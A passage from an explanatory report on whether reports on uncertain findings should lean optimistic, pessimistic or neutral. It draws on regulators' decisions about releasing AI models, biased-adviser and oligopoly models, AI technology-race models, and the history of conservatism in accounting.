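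With these costs, the regulator should block any model whose chance of being dangerous is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8 percent. After a "safe" report from the optimistic form, the chance is still 6.25 percent, so the regulator blocks the model anyway. It also blocks after an alarm, so its expected loss is still 0.90 per model. The optimistic form is therefore useless to the regulator, even though it has the highest informativeness score of the two-way reports. The pessimistic form lets the regulator release the 36 models that are certainly safe. Its only losses come from blocking the other 54 safe models, so its expected loss falls to 0.54 per model.

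Now suppose the loss from releasing a dangerous model is only 5. The regulator should block a model only if the chance of danger is above 1 in 6, or about 16.7 percent. An alarm from the pessimistic form raises the chance to just 15.6 percent, so the regulator ignores it and releases everything, as it would have done with no report. The optimistic form is now the useful one, because it leads the regulator to block the four models that are certainly dangerous.

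| Report (prior of 10 percent) | Informativeness | Expected loss if a missed danger costs 20 | Expected loss if a missed danger costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Every third "safe" changed at random | 0.0023 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Full pessimistic tilt | 0.0056 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| No tilt | 0.0058 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Full optimistic tilt | 0.034 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Three-way report | 0.036 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

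The three-way report matches the better tilt in both columns because it leaves the doubtful cases to the regulator. One doubtful model in ten is dangerous, so blocking doubtful models is the better policy if a missed danger is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Below that ratio, releasing them is better. A regulator with the three-way report can choose the policy that fits how it weighs the two errors. A firm that follows a full tilt has already chosen a policy, and the regulator can't undo that choice.

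A required tilt therefore builds into the report a judgment about how many times worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. The tilt loses nothing compared with a third box if the rule-maker gets this ratio right, but the report has no value for the decision if the ratio is badly wrong. In this example, the optimistic form is useless when a missed danger is more than fifteen times as bad as a false alarm, and the pessimistic form is useless when it is less than 5.4 times as bad.

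A regulator that follows the untilted form has an expected loss exactly halfway between the losses from following the two full tilts, because the coin toss applies each policy to half of the doubtful cases. The untilted form never beats the better tilt here, but it remains of some use for cost ratios between about 4 and 21. This is an argument for neutrality when the rule-maker doesn't know the cost ratio, or when it varies from one model to the next.

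Random relabelling is again a poor way to be cautious. When a missed danger counts twenty times as much as a false alarm, its loss is 0.88, slightly worse than that of the untilted form and far worse than that of a pessimistic tilt confined to doubtful cases.

### Choosing a biased adviser

Political scientists and economists have studied a closely related problem, in which a decision maker can choose whom to ask. In 1985 the political scientist Calvert showed that, under certain reasonable conditions, a rational decision maker who relies on imperfect advice should favour sources that share their leaning, a practice called selective exposure. This holds even if biased advice is no cheaper or more pleasant to hear than other advice.

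Biased advice is valuable when it goes against the adviser's usual bias. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's model to foreign policy and argues that a biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation can warn a leader of harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. For instance, a general who almost always favours force might advise against an attack. Similarly, if Arden had orders to call every doubtful model safe, an alarm from Arden would be strong evidence of danger.

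*Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024) describes an experiment with sources like these, which report the truth if they know it and otherwise name their favourite answer. A rational reader who can consult only one of two such sources does better with the one that favours the answer the reader already thinks more likely, unless the other is sufficiently more reliable. Participants also tended to choose the source that shared their prior when the two were equally reliable. The break-in figures show the same advantage. If the regulator thinks 10 percent of models are dangerous and considers both mistakes equally bad, the optimistic form cuts its wrong decisions from 10 percent to 6 percent, while the pessimistic form doesn't reduce them.

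An experiment by Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) uses sources with two kinds of bias: bias by commission, where a signal may be false, and bias by omission, where a signal that would reveal the truth may never appear. The two can give the same information to a reader who knows how the source decides what to report. If Arden reported every proven case of safety and otherwise stayed silent, the regulator could treat silence as a tick in the "dangerous" box and learn as much as from the full pessimistic form, provided it knew that Arden had run the test.

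*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997), which builds on Calvert's model, suggests that the match between adviser and listener matters, rather than bias in itself. In its model, a policy maker must decide whether to go ahead with a project. Her benefit is her own leaning toward the project plus an unknown amount, equally likely to fall anywhere between two limits. An adviser with his own leaning sees the unknown amount and tells her either to go ahead or not to. He recommends the project when it would benefit him.

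Suppose the unknown amount lies between −10 and 10, and the policy maker's leaning is 2. If she has no adviser, she goes ahead and expects a benefit of 2. Their formula then gives the value of different advisers:

| Adviser's leaning | Policy maker's expected benefit |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3.2 |
| 2 (same as hers) | 3.6 |
| 0 (neutral) | 3.5 |
| −2 | 3.2 |
| −6 | 2.0 (no better than no advice) |

The adviser's leaning sets the cut-off at which he changes from "no" to "yes". The best cut-off is the one the policy maker would choose if she could see the unknown amount, so she wants an adviser who weighs the project as she does. A neutral adviser is slightly worse, and one who favors the project more than she does can be worse still. This is the cost-ratio argument applied to a report made by moving a cut-off.

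Contests between employees raise the same problem. In *Learning from Coarse Information*, Meyer (1991) studied an organisation that will promote one of two workers and learns about their ability from a series of noisy contests. Each contest shows only which worker did better, but the organisation can bias it toward either worker. In the last contest before the decision, the best bias favours the worker who is already ahead, probably because a narrow defeat in a fair contest might not change the organisation's choice, whereas a defeat despite a head start would.

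A regulator with a prior of 10 percent is in a similar position, because "safe" starts out as the more likely answer. In the bell-curve example, raising the cut-off by half a standard deviation, which favours "safe", increases informativeness from 0.0052 to 0.0061, while lowering the cut-off by the same amount reduces informativeness to 0.0038. So moving the cut-off is harmful at even odds but can help a reader who already leans one way.

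Meyer also finds that in some settings an early contest should favour the worker who lost the first round, and that early bias can be worthwhile even when the organisation rates the two workers equally. So the best rule for a single report may not be the best rule for the first report in a series. In *Selecting the Best*, Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2024) find that an organisation that wants the best chance of picking the ablest person must bias its final selection toward early winners, even when performance is almost entirely random.

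In all of this work, someone chooses the bias to suit one decision. A required tilt is less flexible, because the same rule covers every model and every reader. But it avoids one problem with human advisers, whose biases affect how honest they are. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an adviser who shares her politics and another who is better informed but more biased. If the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may have to stop consulting the like-minded one to keep the informed one truthful. A firm that obeys a reporting rule doesn't choose how truthful to be, though the rule itself does not make firms obey.

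A single tilt is harder to choose when people with different stakes rely on the same report. Letterie and Swank add a parliament that must approve the project. If an adviser with a leaning of 2 recommends it, a listener should expect the unknown amount to be 4. That is enough to persuade the policy maker, but not a parliament whose deciding member has a leaning of −4.5. A recommendation from an adviser with a leaning of 1 raises the expected amount to 4.5, which is just enough to persuade parliament. The policy maker might therefore pick the second adviser, even though he suits her own decision slightly less well.

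## What changes when rival firms read the reports too?

A firm's competitors can read its published reports, and what they learn may change how much they produce or how careful they are. In Friedman and colleagues' model, two sellers use each other's reports to decide how much to make, so requiring optimism or pessimism in those reports affects profits, prices and buyers as well as beliefs.

### How a report affects output and profit

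Suppose two firms, Carver and Dunn, sell identical cement. Each decides how many tonnes to make without knowing the other's decision, and the price then settles at the level where everything sells. This is Cournot competition. Suppose also that the profit on each tonne is 120 minus the two firms' combined output.

Carver does best by making 30 tonnes if it expects Dunn to make 60, and 50 tonnes if it expects Dunn to make 20. Each firm's best output is half the difference between 120 and the output it expects from its rival. Both firms' expectations are correct only if each makes 40 tonnes, and each then earns 40 per tonne, or 1,600 in total.

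Profit here equals output squared. *Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993) uses this fact to show that when demand is uncertain, firms earn more on average if their output varies more. Suppose 120 is only an average, and the true figure is 90 in a weak month and 150 in a strong one, with equal chances. Firms that can't tell which month is coming make 40 tonnes each and earn 1,600 on average. Firms that can tell make 30 tonnes each and earn 900 in a weak month, and make 50 tonnes each and earn 2,500 in a strong one, for an average of 1,700. They gain 500 in a weak month because neither overproduces, but lose 300 in a strong month because each firm's extra output lowers the price for the other.

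A noisy public report has a smaller effect of the same kind. The more the firms' beliefs vary from one report to the next, the more their output varies. If the firms know nothing beyond the report, the variance of their beliefs, which is the report's informativeness, determines the gain:

each firm's expected profit = 1,600 + 400 × informativeness

Buyers also gain from more informative reports. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, averages 3,200 + 800 × informativeness. If a demand survey is conclusive 40 percent of the time, settling the inconclusive cases by coin toss adds 16 to each firm's expected profit, and settling them all the same way adds 25.

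### Two reports about the same market

Now suppose two independent surveys cover the same market, each with a 40 percent chance of a conclusive answer, and both firms read both surveys. Out of a hundred months, fifty are strong and fifty are weak.

| Treatment of inconclusive results | Months settled for certain | Informativeness | Gain in each firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss in both surveys | 0 | 0.069 | 28 |
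| "Weak" in one survey, "strong" in the other | 40 | 0.100 | 40 |
| "Weak" in both surveys | 32 | 0.118 | 47 |
| "Inconclusive" in both surveys | 64 | 0.160 | 64 |

The first three informativeness scores are the same as for two independent tests of one AI model. If both surveys count doubtful months as weak, they can identify only strong months with certainty, but the firms can still estimate a chance of about 74 percent that any one of the remaining 68 months is weak.

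Opposite tilts settle more months, twenty of each kind, but leave the firms at even odds in the remaining sixty. Opposite tilts score lower overall because the common tilt gives the firms a fairly good guess in the months it doesn't settle. A firm that acts only when it is certain of the answer, whichever it is, might still prefer opposite tilts. The three-way report is again better than either, because it settles all 64 months in which at least one survey finds the answer.

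### When firms report what they already know

So far, Carver and Dunn have known only what is in the public reports. In the 2016 model, each firm observes a shock before it reports, and much of the news in its report is therefore for its rival. The shock may be specific to one firm, such as a breakdown in Carver's kiln, or industry-wide, such as a slump in construction.

Friedman and colleagues find that bias can raise or lower expected industry profits and expected consumer surplus, depending on the kind of shock and how strongly the products compete. Expected social welfare always rises with bias. This holds for both kinds of shock, and for substitutes, such as two brands of cement, as well as complements, such as cement and gravel.

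These results can fit together in a simplified model, reconstructed here from Darrough's equations for demand and output, though the original model may differ in its details. Let t measure how closely the products compete, with 1 for identical products, 0 for unrelated ones and negative values for complements. Carver's profit per tonne is 120 plus a shock, minus Carver's output, minus t times Dunn's output. With firm-specific shocks, each firm has its own shock of +30 or −30. With an industry-wide shock, both firms face the average of two such numbers, and each firm observes one of them. Each firm knows its own number exactly, but its accounting system can produce only one of two reports, with the 70 and 30 percent rates of the earlier test.

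The table shows what happens on average if a rule replaces the untilted reports with fully tilted ones.

| Kind of shock | Products | Change in industry profit | Change in consumer surplus | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-specific | Identical (t = 1) | +49.5 | −11.3 | +38.3 |
| Firm-specific | Partial substitutes (t = 0.5) | +8.5 | −1.5 | +6.9 |
| Firm-specific | Close complements (t = −0.9) | +36.1 | −7.8 | +28.3 |
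| Industry-wide | Identical (t = 1) | −1.1 | +3.9 | +2.8 |
| Industry-wide | Partial substitutes (t = 0.5) | +2.8 | +4.7 | +7.5 |
| Industry-wide | Close complements (t = −0.9) | +56.8 | −1.7 | +55.1 |

When products are identical and shocks are firm-specific, Dunn cuts its output if it learns that Carver's costs have fallen, leaving more of the market to Carver. This shifts production to the lower-cost firm and raises profits. But Dunn's cut offsets part of Carver's expansion, so total output varies less than it would if Dunn didn't know about Carver's costs. Buyers lose a little because they benefit from variation in total output, much as firms benefit from variation in their own.

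When firms sell identical products and a shock affects the whole industry, they respond in the same direction. News of strong demand leads both to expand, which benefits buyers, but the firms lose slightly more from the extra competition than they gain from knowing the market better.

The welfare column is positive throughout because the winners always gain more than the losers lose. In this version, the gain compared with having no reports is as follows, where V is 3,600 times the informativeness of each report:

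welfare gain with firm-specific shocks = V × (20t² − 3t⁴) / [4(4 − t²)²]

welfare gain with an industry-wide shock = V × (12 − 4t − 3t²) / [16(2 + t)²]

Both expressions are positive for every t between −1 and 1, except that the first is zero when the products are unrelated and neither firm cares about the other's costs. When the prior is even, a tilt in either direction raises V and therefore also raises welfare. The improvement is modest, as the 38 in the first row of the table is about half a percent of total welfare.

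Welfare in this calculation is the sum of profits and consumer surplus. It leaves out harm to anyone who neither makes nor buys the product, which is the harm that Arden and Brill's regulator is trying to prevent.

### What the firms would choose for themselves

Friedman and colleagues also consider firms that choose whether to bias their reports, and identify conditions under which that choice could conflict with the policy that maximises welfare. In the simplified version, a conflict may arise when the shock is industry-wide and the products are partial substitutes, with t at 0.5. If Carver alone adopts a full tilt, its expected profit falls by 1.8, because Dunn learns more about demand and responds. If Dunn alone adopts one, Carver's expected profit rises by 3.2. Both firms would gain 1.4 if both tilted, but each does better by not tilting, whatever the other does.

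A firm might therefore choose neutrality out of self-interest, because competitors learn the least from an untilted report when the odds are even. A rule could make both firms better off here by requiring the tilt that neither would adopt alone. There is no such conflict when shocks are firm-specific, since each firm gains from making its own report more informative.

Darrough found the same pattern in an earlier model in which firms decide how much random noise to add to what they disclose. Each firm commits to a policy before learning anything, and always does best with either full disclosure or none. Firms that compete on output commit to disclose their costs, which are specific to each firm, but not what they know about demand, which is common to both. Yet if t is below about 0.83, both firms would earn more, and buyers would also gain, if both firms had to disclose what they know about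 demand. Darrough compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, and notes that a regulator able to penalise firms could enforce disclosure where a voluntary trade association probably could not. Above 0.83, mandatory disclosure would lower the firms' profits, so they have no reason to support it.

These incentives depend on how firms compete. Darrough finds that firms that set prices are willing to disclose demand but not costs, the reverse of firms that set quantities. To predict which information firms would like to hide, an observer needs to know which kind of competition their industry resembles.

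A firm that made no commitment may change its mind about disclosing once it knows what it has to report. In Darrough's model, a firm with bad news about demand usually wants its rival to know, so that the rival produces less, while a firm with good news would prefer to keep quiet. But if the rival expects the firm to have information, it may take silence as a sign of good news. The firm discloses about 91 percent of what it might learn when the rival thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it has information, and about 59 percent when the rival thinks the chance is 10 percent.

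*Market Exit Through Divestment* reaches different conclusions about profits. In its model, accounting bias always lowers firms' profits if investors can't abandon a project midway. If they can, conservative rules may lead them to abandon more projects, and the remaining firms gain the market share of those that leave. Investors, buyers and society as a whole can all benefit. This benefit comes from softer competition, whereas the benefit in the 2016 model comes from better information, so evidence that an industry did well under conservative rules would not show which was responsible.

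### Replacing output with safety effort

AI developers also respond to news about their rivals, but a regulator is more concerned with how much care they take than with how much they produce. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that each choose a level of safety while racing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology, such as an advanced AI system or a biological weapon. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), applies the model to firms as well.

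Each competitor starts with a capability x, equally likely to be anywhere between zero and an upper limit μ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its performance in the race is x − s, so each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. After a success, the winner receives 1 and the loser receives 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between them. When η = 1, a competitor considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

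The better performer usually wins, but luck plays a part. If k₁ and k₂ are the two performances, the first competitor's chance of winning is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The decisiveness of the race, m, measures how strongly a lead in performance affects who wins. A competitor with a lead of 0.2 wins about 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 5 and 98 percent if m is 20.

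Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations: neither side knows even its own capability, each side knows only its own, or both capabilities are public. Making capabilities public can reduce the danger, because competitors who discover that they are far apart have less reason to neglect safety. The leader can be careful and still stay ahead, and the laggard gains little from taking risks. But competitors who discover that they are close may give up a great deal of safety to get ahead.

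The size of these effects is easiest to see in a perfectly decisive race, in which the better performer always wins. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, for example, a leader ahead by 0.9 or more takes no risk. The chance of disaster is 50 percent if the lead is 0.45, and 90 percent if it is 0.09.

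If each side knows only its own capability, it can't tell whether the race is close. Its safety level is its capability divided by one plus the enmity, again up to a maximum of 1, so weak competitors are more reckless than strong ones. Averaging over all possible capabilities with these formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

| Upper limit on capability (μ), with enmity at 0.9 | Neither capability known | Each side knows its own | Both capabilities public |
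|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |

With the narrower range, letting rivals read the reports slightly lowers the chance of disaster. With the wider range, it raises that chance by about eight percentage points. A wider range makes weak winners rarer, because a weak competitor can win only if its rival is weak too. Close races also become rarer, but more slowly, and every close race is dangerous when rivals can read the reports.

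Armstrong and colleagues had earlier assumed a race in which luck plays no part, and found that public information could increase the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that luck can reverse this result. For an enmity of 0.9 and an upper limit of 1.44, they find that public information is riskier than private information only if m is above about 6. At that level, a competitor in an even race who gives up 0.1 of safety raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 percent. As the reward for cutting corners falls, closely matched competitors who know they are matched become more careful faster than competitors who don't know their rival's capability.

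The effect of publicity on AI risk depends partly on how decisive the race to build advanced AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it could be highly decisive if progress comes mainly from applying more computing power to known methods, because a small lead would then be hard to overcome. In that case, they argue, developers would reduce risk by concealing their performance. If researchers must instead search among many uncertain approaches, luck matters more and openness is safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify.

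### What the race model leaves out

The historical evidence is suggestive at best. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one case for each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap. The space race is their example of public information and a small gap. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which had not prioritized speed, launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without prompting its rivals to race.

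Their example of a large gap under private information fits the model less well. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The Air Force was badly wrong about who was ahead, whereas competitors in the model are uncertain but never systematically mistaken. The case may therefore be better evidence about the danger of false beliefs than about secrecy.

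The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety level matter too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each side alone loses the performance it gives up for caution, while the benefit depends partly on the other side. In the first row of the table above, if winner and loser matter equally, the chance of disaster when neither capability is known rises from 44 to 69 percent. This version may be closer to the situation of AI developers, who can release dangerous models without being first. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races between states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to its competitor, or not very capable, uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

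More seriously, the model assumes that competitors already know how much safety each unit of effort produces. Real developers test their systems partly to find out what is dangerous and how to fix it. The model leaves out this benefit, so its result that learning their own capability never makes competitors safer is not a good reason to avoid testing. The model can show that publishing results has a downside, but not that the downside outweighs the value of the tests.

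The model also leaves out noisy reports and tilts. Its information is all or nothing, and neither side decides what to reveal. Some arithmetic with the break-in test suggests what a tilt might do. Suppose Arden's and Brill's models are each equally likely to be dangerous or safe, independently, and each firm publishes a two-way report from a test that is conclusive 40 percent of the time. A full tilt raises the informativeness of each report by a little over half. But the rivals also want to know whether their models are at the same level, and the informativeness of the two reports on that question rises by a factor of about 2.4, from 0.006 to 0.016.

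A tilt would therefore make it easier for Arden and Brill to learn whether they are far apart or level. Two alarming reports prove that both firms have dangerous models if the tilt is fully optimistic. Under a full pessimistic tilt, two alarming reports are weak evidence, and only two reassuring reports prove that the firms are level. The race model treats a close race the same at any level of capability, but a regulator would probably worry more about rivals who have just learned that both their models are dangerous.

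In the cement market, a more informative report always raised total welfare, even when one side lost. But a more informative report may not improve safety when rivals read it, because the same information can calm one race and intensify another. A regulator that receives Arden's report in confidence can learn just as much from it without Brill finding out how close the race is.

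## What has accounting learned from requiring cautious reports?

Most of the tilts discussed so far exist only in models, but accountants have long experience of a real one, toward caution. Basu (2009), in *Conservatism Research*, traces it to the Middle Ages, when the Tuscan merchant Francesco Datini valued his stock at its cost or its market price, whichever was lower. France wrote this rule into its commercial code in 1673. In 1906 an English court held that a balance sheet is mainly meant to show that a company's position is at least as good as stated, not to rule out that it is better.

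### Weaker proof for losses than for gains

Suppose a printing company buys a press for $100,000. A year later, fairly good evidence suggests that the press is worth only $70,000. Accountants call such an asset impaired, and under a conservative rule the company records a $30,000 loss at once. If equally good evidence had suggested a value of $130,000, the company would have recorded no gain until it sold the press.

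Accountants call this conditional conservatism, because the treatment depends on the news. Under unconditional conservatism, the company would understate the press's value whatever happened, for instance by writing off most of its cost in the first year. A reader who knows this can largely correct for it, as with the earnings report that is always five cents too low. A reader can't correct for conditional conservatism in the same way, because an unchanged figure of $100,000 might mean that the press has kept its value or risen in value.

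Basu's survey suggests that accountants confused conditional and unconditional conservatism for much of the twentieth century. Critics of conservatism mainly complained that overstating expenses now leads to overstated income later, and Basu argues that this complaint applies directly to unconditional conservatism.

### Measuring the tilt

Basu (1997), in *The conservatism principle and the asymmetric timeliness of earnings*, devised the standard test for conditional conservatism. It uses a company's share return to measure the year's news, assuming that share prices respond quickly to both good and bad news. If accountants demand less proof of losses than of gains, that year's earnings should follow share prices more closely when prices fall than when they rise.

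The test fits this equation to data on earnings and returns:

earnings / share price at the start of the year = a₀ + a₁D + b₀R + b₁(R × D)

R is the return on the shares, and D is 1 if the return is negative and 0 otherwise. b₀ measures how strongly earnings respond to good news, and b₀ + b₁ measures how strongly they respond to bad news. If b₀ is 0.05 and b₁ is 0.15, a 20 percent rise in the share price goes with one extra cent of earnings per dollar of share price, and a 20 percent fall goes with four cents less. Basu found that earnings were two to six times as sensitive to negative returns as to positive ones.

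Researchers still argue about the method. *On Estimating Conditional Conservatism* calls evidence of possible bias in such estimates important, while *Econometrics of the Basu Asymmetric Timeliness Coefficient and Accounting Conservatism* concludes that much of the criticism rests on a misunderstanding of what researchers use the test for. Even a perfect estimate would show only that accounts lean toward bad news, not whether readers learn more from them than from neutral accounts.

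Basu thought that conservative accounting is so widespread that it probably solves some problem for the companies that use it. Its survival is weak evidence of this, though, because commercial codes required some conservative methods and income taxes encouraged others. Justifying conservatism therefore requires showing a specific benefit, and researchers have looked for one mainly in lending.

### Early warnings for lenders

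A lender gets back the same loan and interest whether the borrower doubles in value or just survives, but can lose heavily if the borrower fails. Lenders therefore care more about bad news than good. Many loan contracts include covenants, which are promises to keep certain financial figures within limits. A covenant might require debt to stay below three times yearly earnings. A company with debts of 270 and earnings of 100 has a ratio of 2.7 and meets that condition. If it has to record a loss of 15 immediately, its earnings fall to 85, the ratio rises to about 3.2, and the lender can demand more security, a higher interest rate or early repayment.

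Zhang (2008), in *The contracting benefits of accounting conservatism to lenders and borrowers*, tested whether conservative accounts produce more of these warnings and whether lenders reward them. Zhang began with 4,339 companies whose shares had lost more than 30 percent in at least one month of 1999 or 2000, because a shock of that size is likely to strain covenants. Excluding companies with little long-term debt, too few years of data or no available loan contract left 327, of which 98 reported breaking a covenant.

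Zhang used four measures of each company's conservatism before it took out the loan. Two came from Basu's test, and the other two were based on occasional large drops in earnings and on accumulated write-downs and similar charges. The analysis also controlled for the company's size, debt, profitability and credit rating, among other things.

More conservative companies were more likely to break a covenant on all four measures, although only three of the links were statistically significant. On one measure, companies at the upper quartile of conservatism were about ten percentage points more likely to do so than companies at the lower quartile. They also paid about 0.38 percentage points less interest, which is a large discount when the median loan cost 1.5 points more than the benchmark rate. (One sentence in the paper names these quartiles the other way round, but the estimate itself is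 negative, so the more conservative borrowers paid less.)

The evidence that warnings came earlier is much weaker, because only one of the four measures predicted a quicker breach after the share price fell. Early warning is the benefit that conservatism is supposed to provide. A rule that made alarms more common for sound and failing companies alike would also produce more breaches. Zhang accepts that too many breaches can be false alarms that take up lenders' time and money, but the study counts breaches without separating justified ones from false ones.

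The lower interest rates are better evidence that lenders value conservatism, because lenders gave up income for it. But the more cautious companies may have been safer in ways the analysis missed. A "big bath", in which managers pile losses into one bad year to make later years look better, could also register as conservatism on two of the measures. If a rule made every company equally cautious, none would get a lower rate for being more cautious than the rest.

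### Can conservatism make loans worse?

Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues (2009), in *Accounting Conservatism and the Efficiency of Debt Contracts*, use a theoretical model to reach the opposite conclusion, that conservatism makes debt contracts less efficient. The reports in their model follow Basu's description of conservatism. They derive the best covenant and interest rate for each degree of conservatism, given the conflict of interest between lenders and a company's owners. Allowing the covenant to vary is important because a lender who can adjust it doesn't have to rely on the accounts for caution.

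A calculation separate from their model shows how cautious reports can do harm. Suppose that 20 of 100 borrowing companies are failing and should close early, and that the accounts, like the break-in test, settle 40 percent of cases and leave the rest in doubt. Closing a failing company saves 1, and closing a sound one destroys 1. If accountants report every doubtful company as sound, the lender closes eight failing companies and saves 8. If they report every doubtful company as failing, the bad reports cover all 20 failing companies and 48 sound ones. Acting on those reports would lose 28, so the lender and the owners would do better to ignore them.

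The conservative report is better only if closing a failing company saves more than four times as much value as closing a sound one destroys. A lender might believe this because it can recover its loan when a sound company closes, while the owners bear most of the lost value. A report that suits the lender can therefore reduce the total value that the lender and owners share.

Zhang's prediction about breaches assumes a fixed covenant, whereas Gigler and colleagues let the covenant change with the accounts. To defend this assumption, Zhang cites research by Beatty and others suggesting that lenders can't get all the conservatism they want by changing the accounting definitions in a contract. If that is right, contracts can't fully replace conservative accounts. Zhang's findings on interest rates don't settle the dispute, because they show borrowers' gain when the loan begins but not the later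 losses from closing or restricting sound companies.

### When a manager's pay depends on the report

A tilt may also be useful through its effect on the people whose work the report measures. Chen and colleagues study an owner who uses one report both to plan capacity and to pay a manager. In their numerical example, average demand is 40 if the manager works hard at selling and 36 otherwise. Demand can differ from the average by up to 10 units if the manager also does careful market research, and by up to 18 if not.

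In the capacity decision, demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 50 with both kinds of effort. A cut-off of 40 between "Good" and "Bad" leaves the owner with a range of ten units after either report, and the best plan misses demand by an average of 2.5 units. A cut-off of 45 usually leaves a wider range, and the average miss rises to about 3.1. The unbiased cut-off of 40 remains best even if building too much costs more than building too little, because the owner can allow for that when choosing capacity. In the regulator's choice between blocking and releasing a model, by contrast, the best tilt depended on how bad each mistake was. The capacity result relies on demand being spread evenly over its range.

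Now suppose the owner can't see whether the manager works hard at selling. Hard work raises the chance of a Good report by 20 percentage points, but the manager finds it as unpleasant as losing 1.5, so the bonus for a Good report must be 7.5. With a cut-off of 40, the owner pays this bonus half the time, at an average cost of 3.75. Raising the cut-off to 42 lowers the chance of a Good report to 40% but leaves the 20-point difference unchanged, so the same bonus motivates the manager at an average cost of only 3.00. This argument for conservatism assumes the owner can't fine the manager for a Bad report. An owner who could impose fines could recover the excess pay without moving the cut-off.

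If the owner must also motivate the manager to do market research, the best tilt reverses. Research makes results near the average more common. With a cut-off of 40, the chance of a Good report is 50 percent whether or not the manager does research, so no bonus can encourage it. With a cut-off of 38, the chance is 60 percent with research and about 56 percent without it. The owner therefore needs a liberal system, which counts average results as Good. Chen and colleagues show that this holds even if the owner can fine the manager.

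They also work out the best cut-offs for a report with four grades:

| What the owner uses the report for | Best cut-offs |
|---|---|
| Planning capacity only | 35, 40 and 45 |
| Planning, and motivating sales effort | 35.3, 40.7 and 46 |
| Planning, and motivating both sales effort and research | 33.7, 39.1 and 44.6 |

The shifts are small because a larger shift would make the report less useful for planning. If research were the only effort the owner couldn't see, the owner could use either a liberal system and reward Good reports, or a conservative one and reward Bad reports.

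### Offsetting managers who exaggerate

Managers can also influence the evidence that goes into a report. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Chen, Hemmer and Zhang showing that conservative principles can weaken the incentive to manipulate earnings. Gao argued in 2013 that a conservative rule can offset managers' upward manipulation.

Suppose a company may record a gain on its press only if an appraisal reaches $110,000, and managers can persuade any appraiser to add $10,000. Raising the requirement to $120,000 cancels the exaggeration exactly, so the company may record a gain only when an honest appraisal would have reached $110,000.

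This works only if managers exaggerate in a known direction and by a predictable amount. If half of them are honest, no single requirement treats both groups correctly. The higher requirement excludes honest companies with appraisals between $110,000 and $120,000, while the lower one lets in companies that exaggerated. The correction also fails if managers exaggerate more when the requirement rises.

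### A rule on paper and a tilt in practice

Research on China suggests that adopting a cautious rule doesn't guarantee cautious reports. In a 2000 study described in Basu's survey, Ball, Robin and Wu compared earnings under Chinese domestic standards with earnings under international ones. They found that the accounts generally lacked conservatism under both, and attributed this to companies' incentives.

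Later studies in the survey support the view that incentives matter. Privately owned companies reported more conservatively than state-owned ones, and borrowers from state-controlled lenders reported less conservatively than other borrowers. Clients of the large international audit firms reported more conservatively than other auditors' clients. Standards seem to have had some effect too. Chen, Gul and Wu found that conservatism increased as Chinese standards became stricter, and that companies facing more demand for cautious accounts responded more. But Basu notes that incentives and monitoring probably changed over the same period.

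A reader who assumed that every company applied the written rule equally would therefore have misjudged many of the reports.

### Neutrality and prudence

Accounting rule-makers have changed their minds about conservatism more than once. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets standards in the United States, and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) sets standards that many other countries use. Each has a conceptual framework, a statement of principles that guides it when writing rules.

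The FASB's Concepts Statement No. 2 (1980, reproduced by Accounting Research Manager) defines bias as a measure's tendency to be consistently too high or too low, and distinguishes a biased method from a sound one that someone misapplies. It also notes that a range can sometimes convey information more reliably than a single figure, which resembles the argument for adding an "inconclusive" box to the regulator's form.

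The statement allowed caution in doubtful cases. Zhang quotes its guidance that when two estimates are about equally likely, an accountant should use the less optimistic one. But according to Basu's survey, the statement also warned that conservatism tends to conflict with neutrality and with comparability between reports. The international framework of 1989 also included prudence as one aspect of reliable information.

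In 2010 the two boards issued a joint chapter that left prudence out. According to the explanatory material to the IASB's *Conceptual Framework*, the IASB had concluded that prudence was inconsistent with neutrality, because telling accountants to be prudent was likely to produce bias even if the framework prohibited deliberate misstatement. It also objected that understating assets in one period often inflates performance later. For example, if the printing company writes its press down to $70,000 and sells it for $100,000 the next year, it reports a $30,000 loss and then an equal gain, although it sold the press for what it paid. Critics replied that caution counteracts managers' optimism, and that a biased figure can be more relevant to some readers.

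The IASB restored the word "prudence" in 2018, but only in one of its two common meanings. "Cautious prudence" means taking care with uncertain judgments, without treating gains more strictly than losses. The board accepted that such care could help counter managers' natural optimism and so make reports more neutral. It also found that removing the word had caused confusion and had led some people to think international accounts were imprudent.

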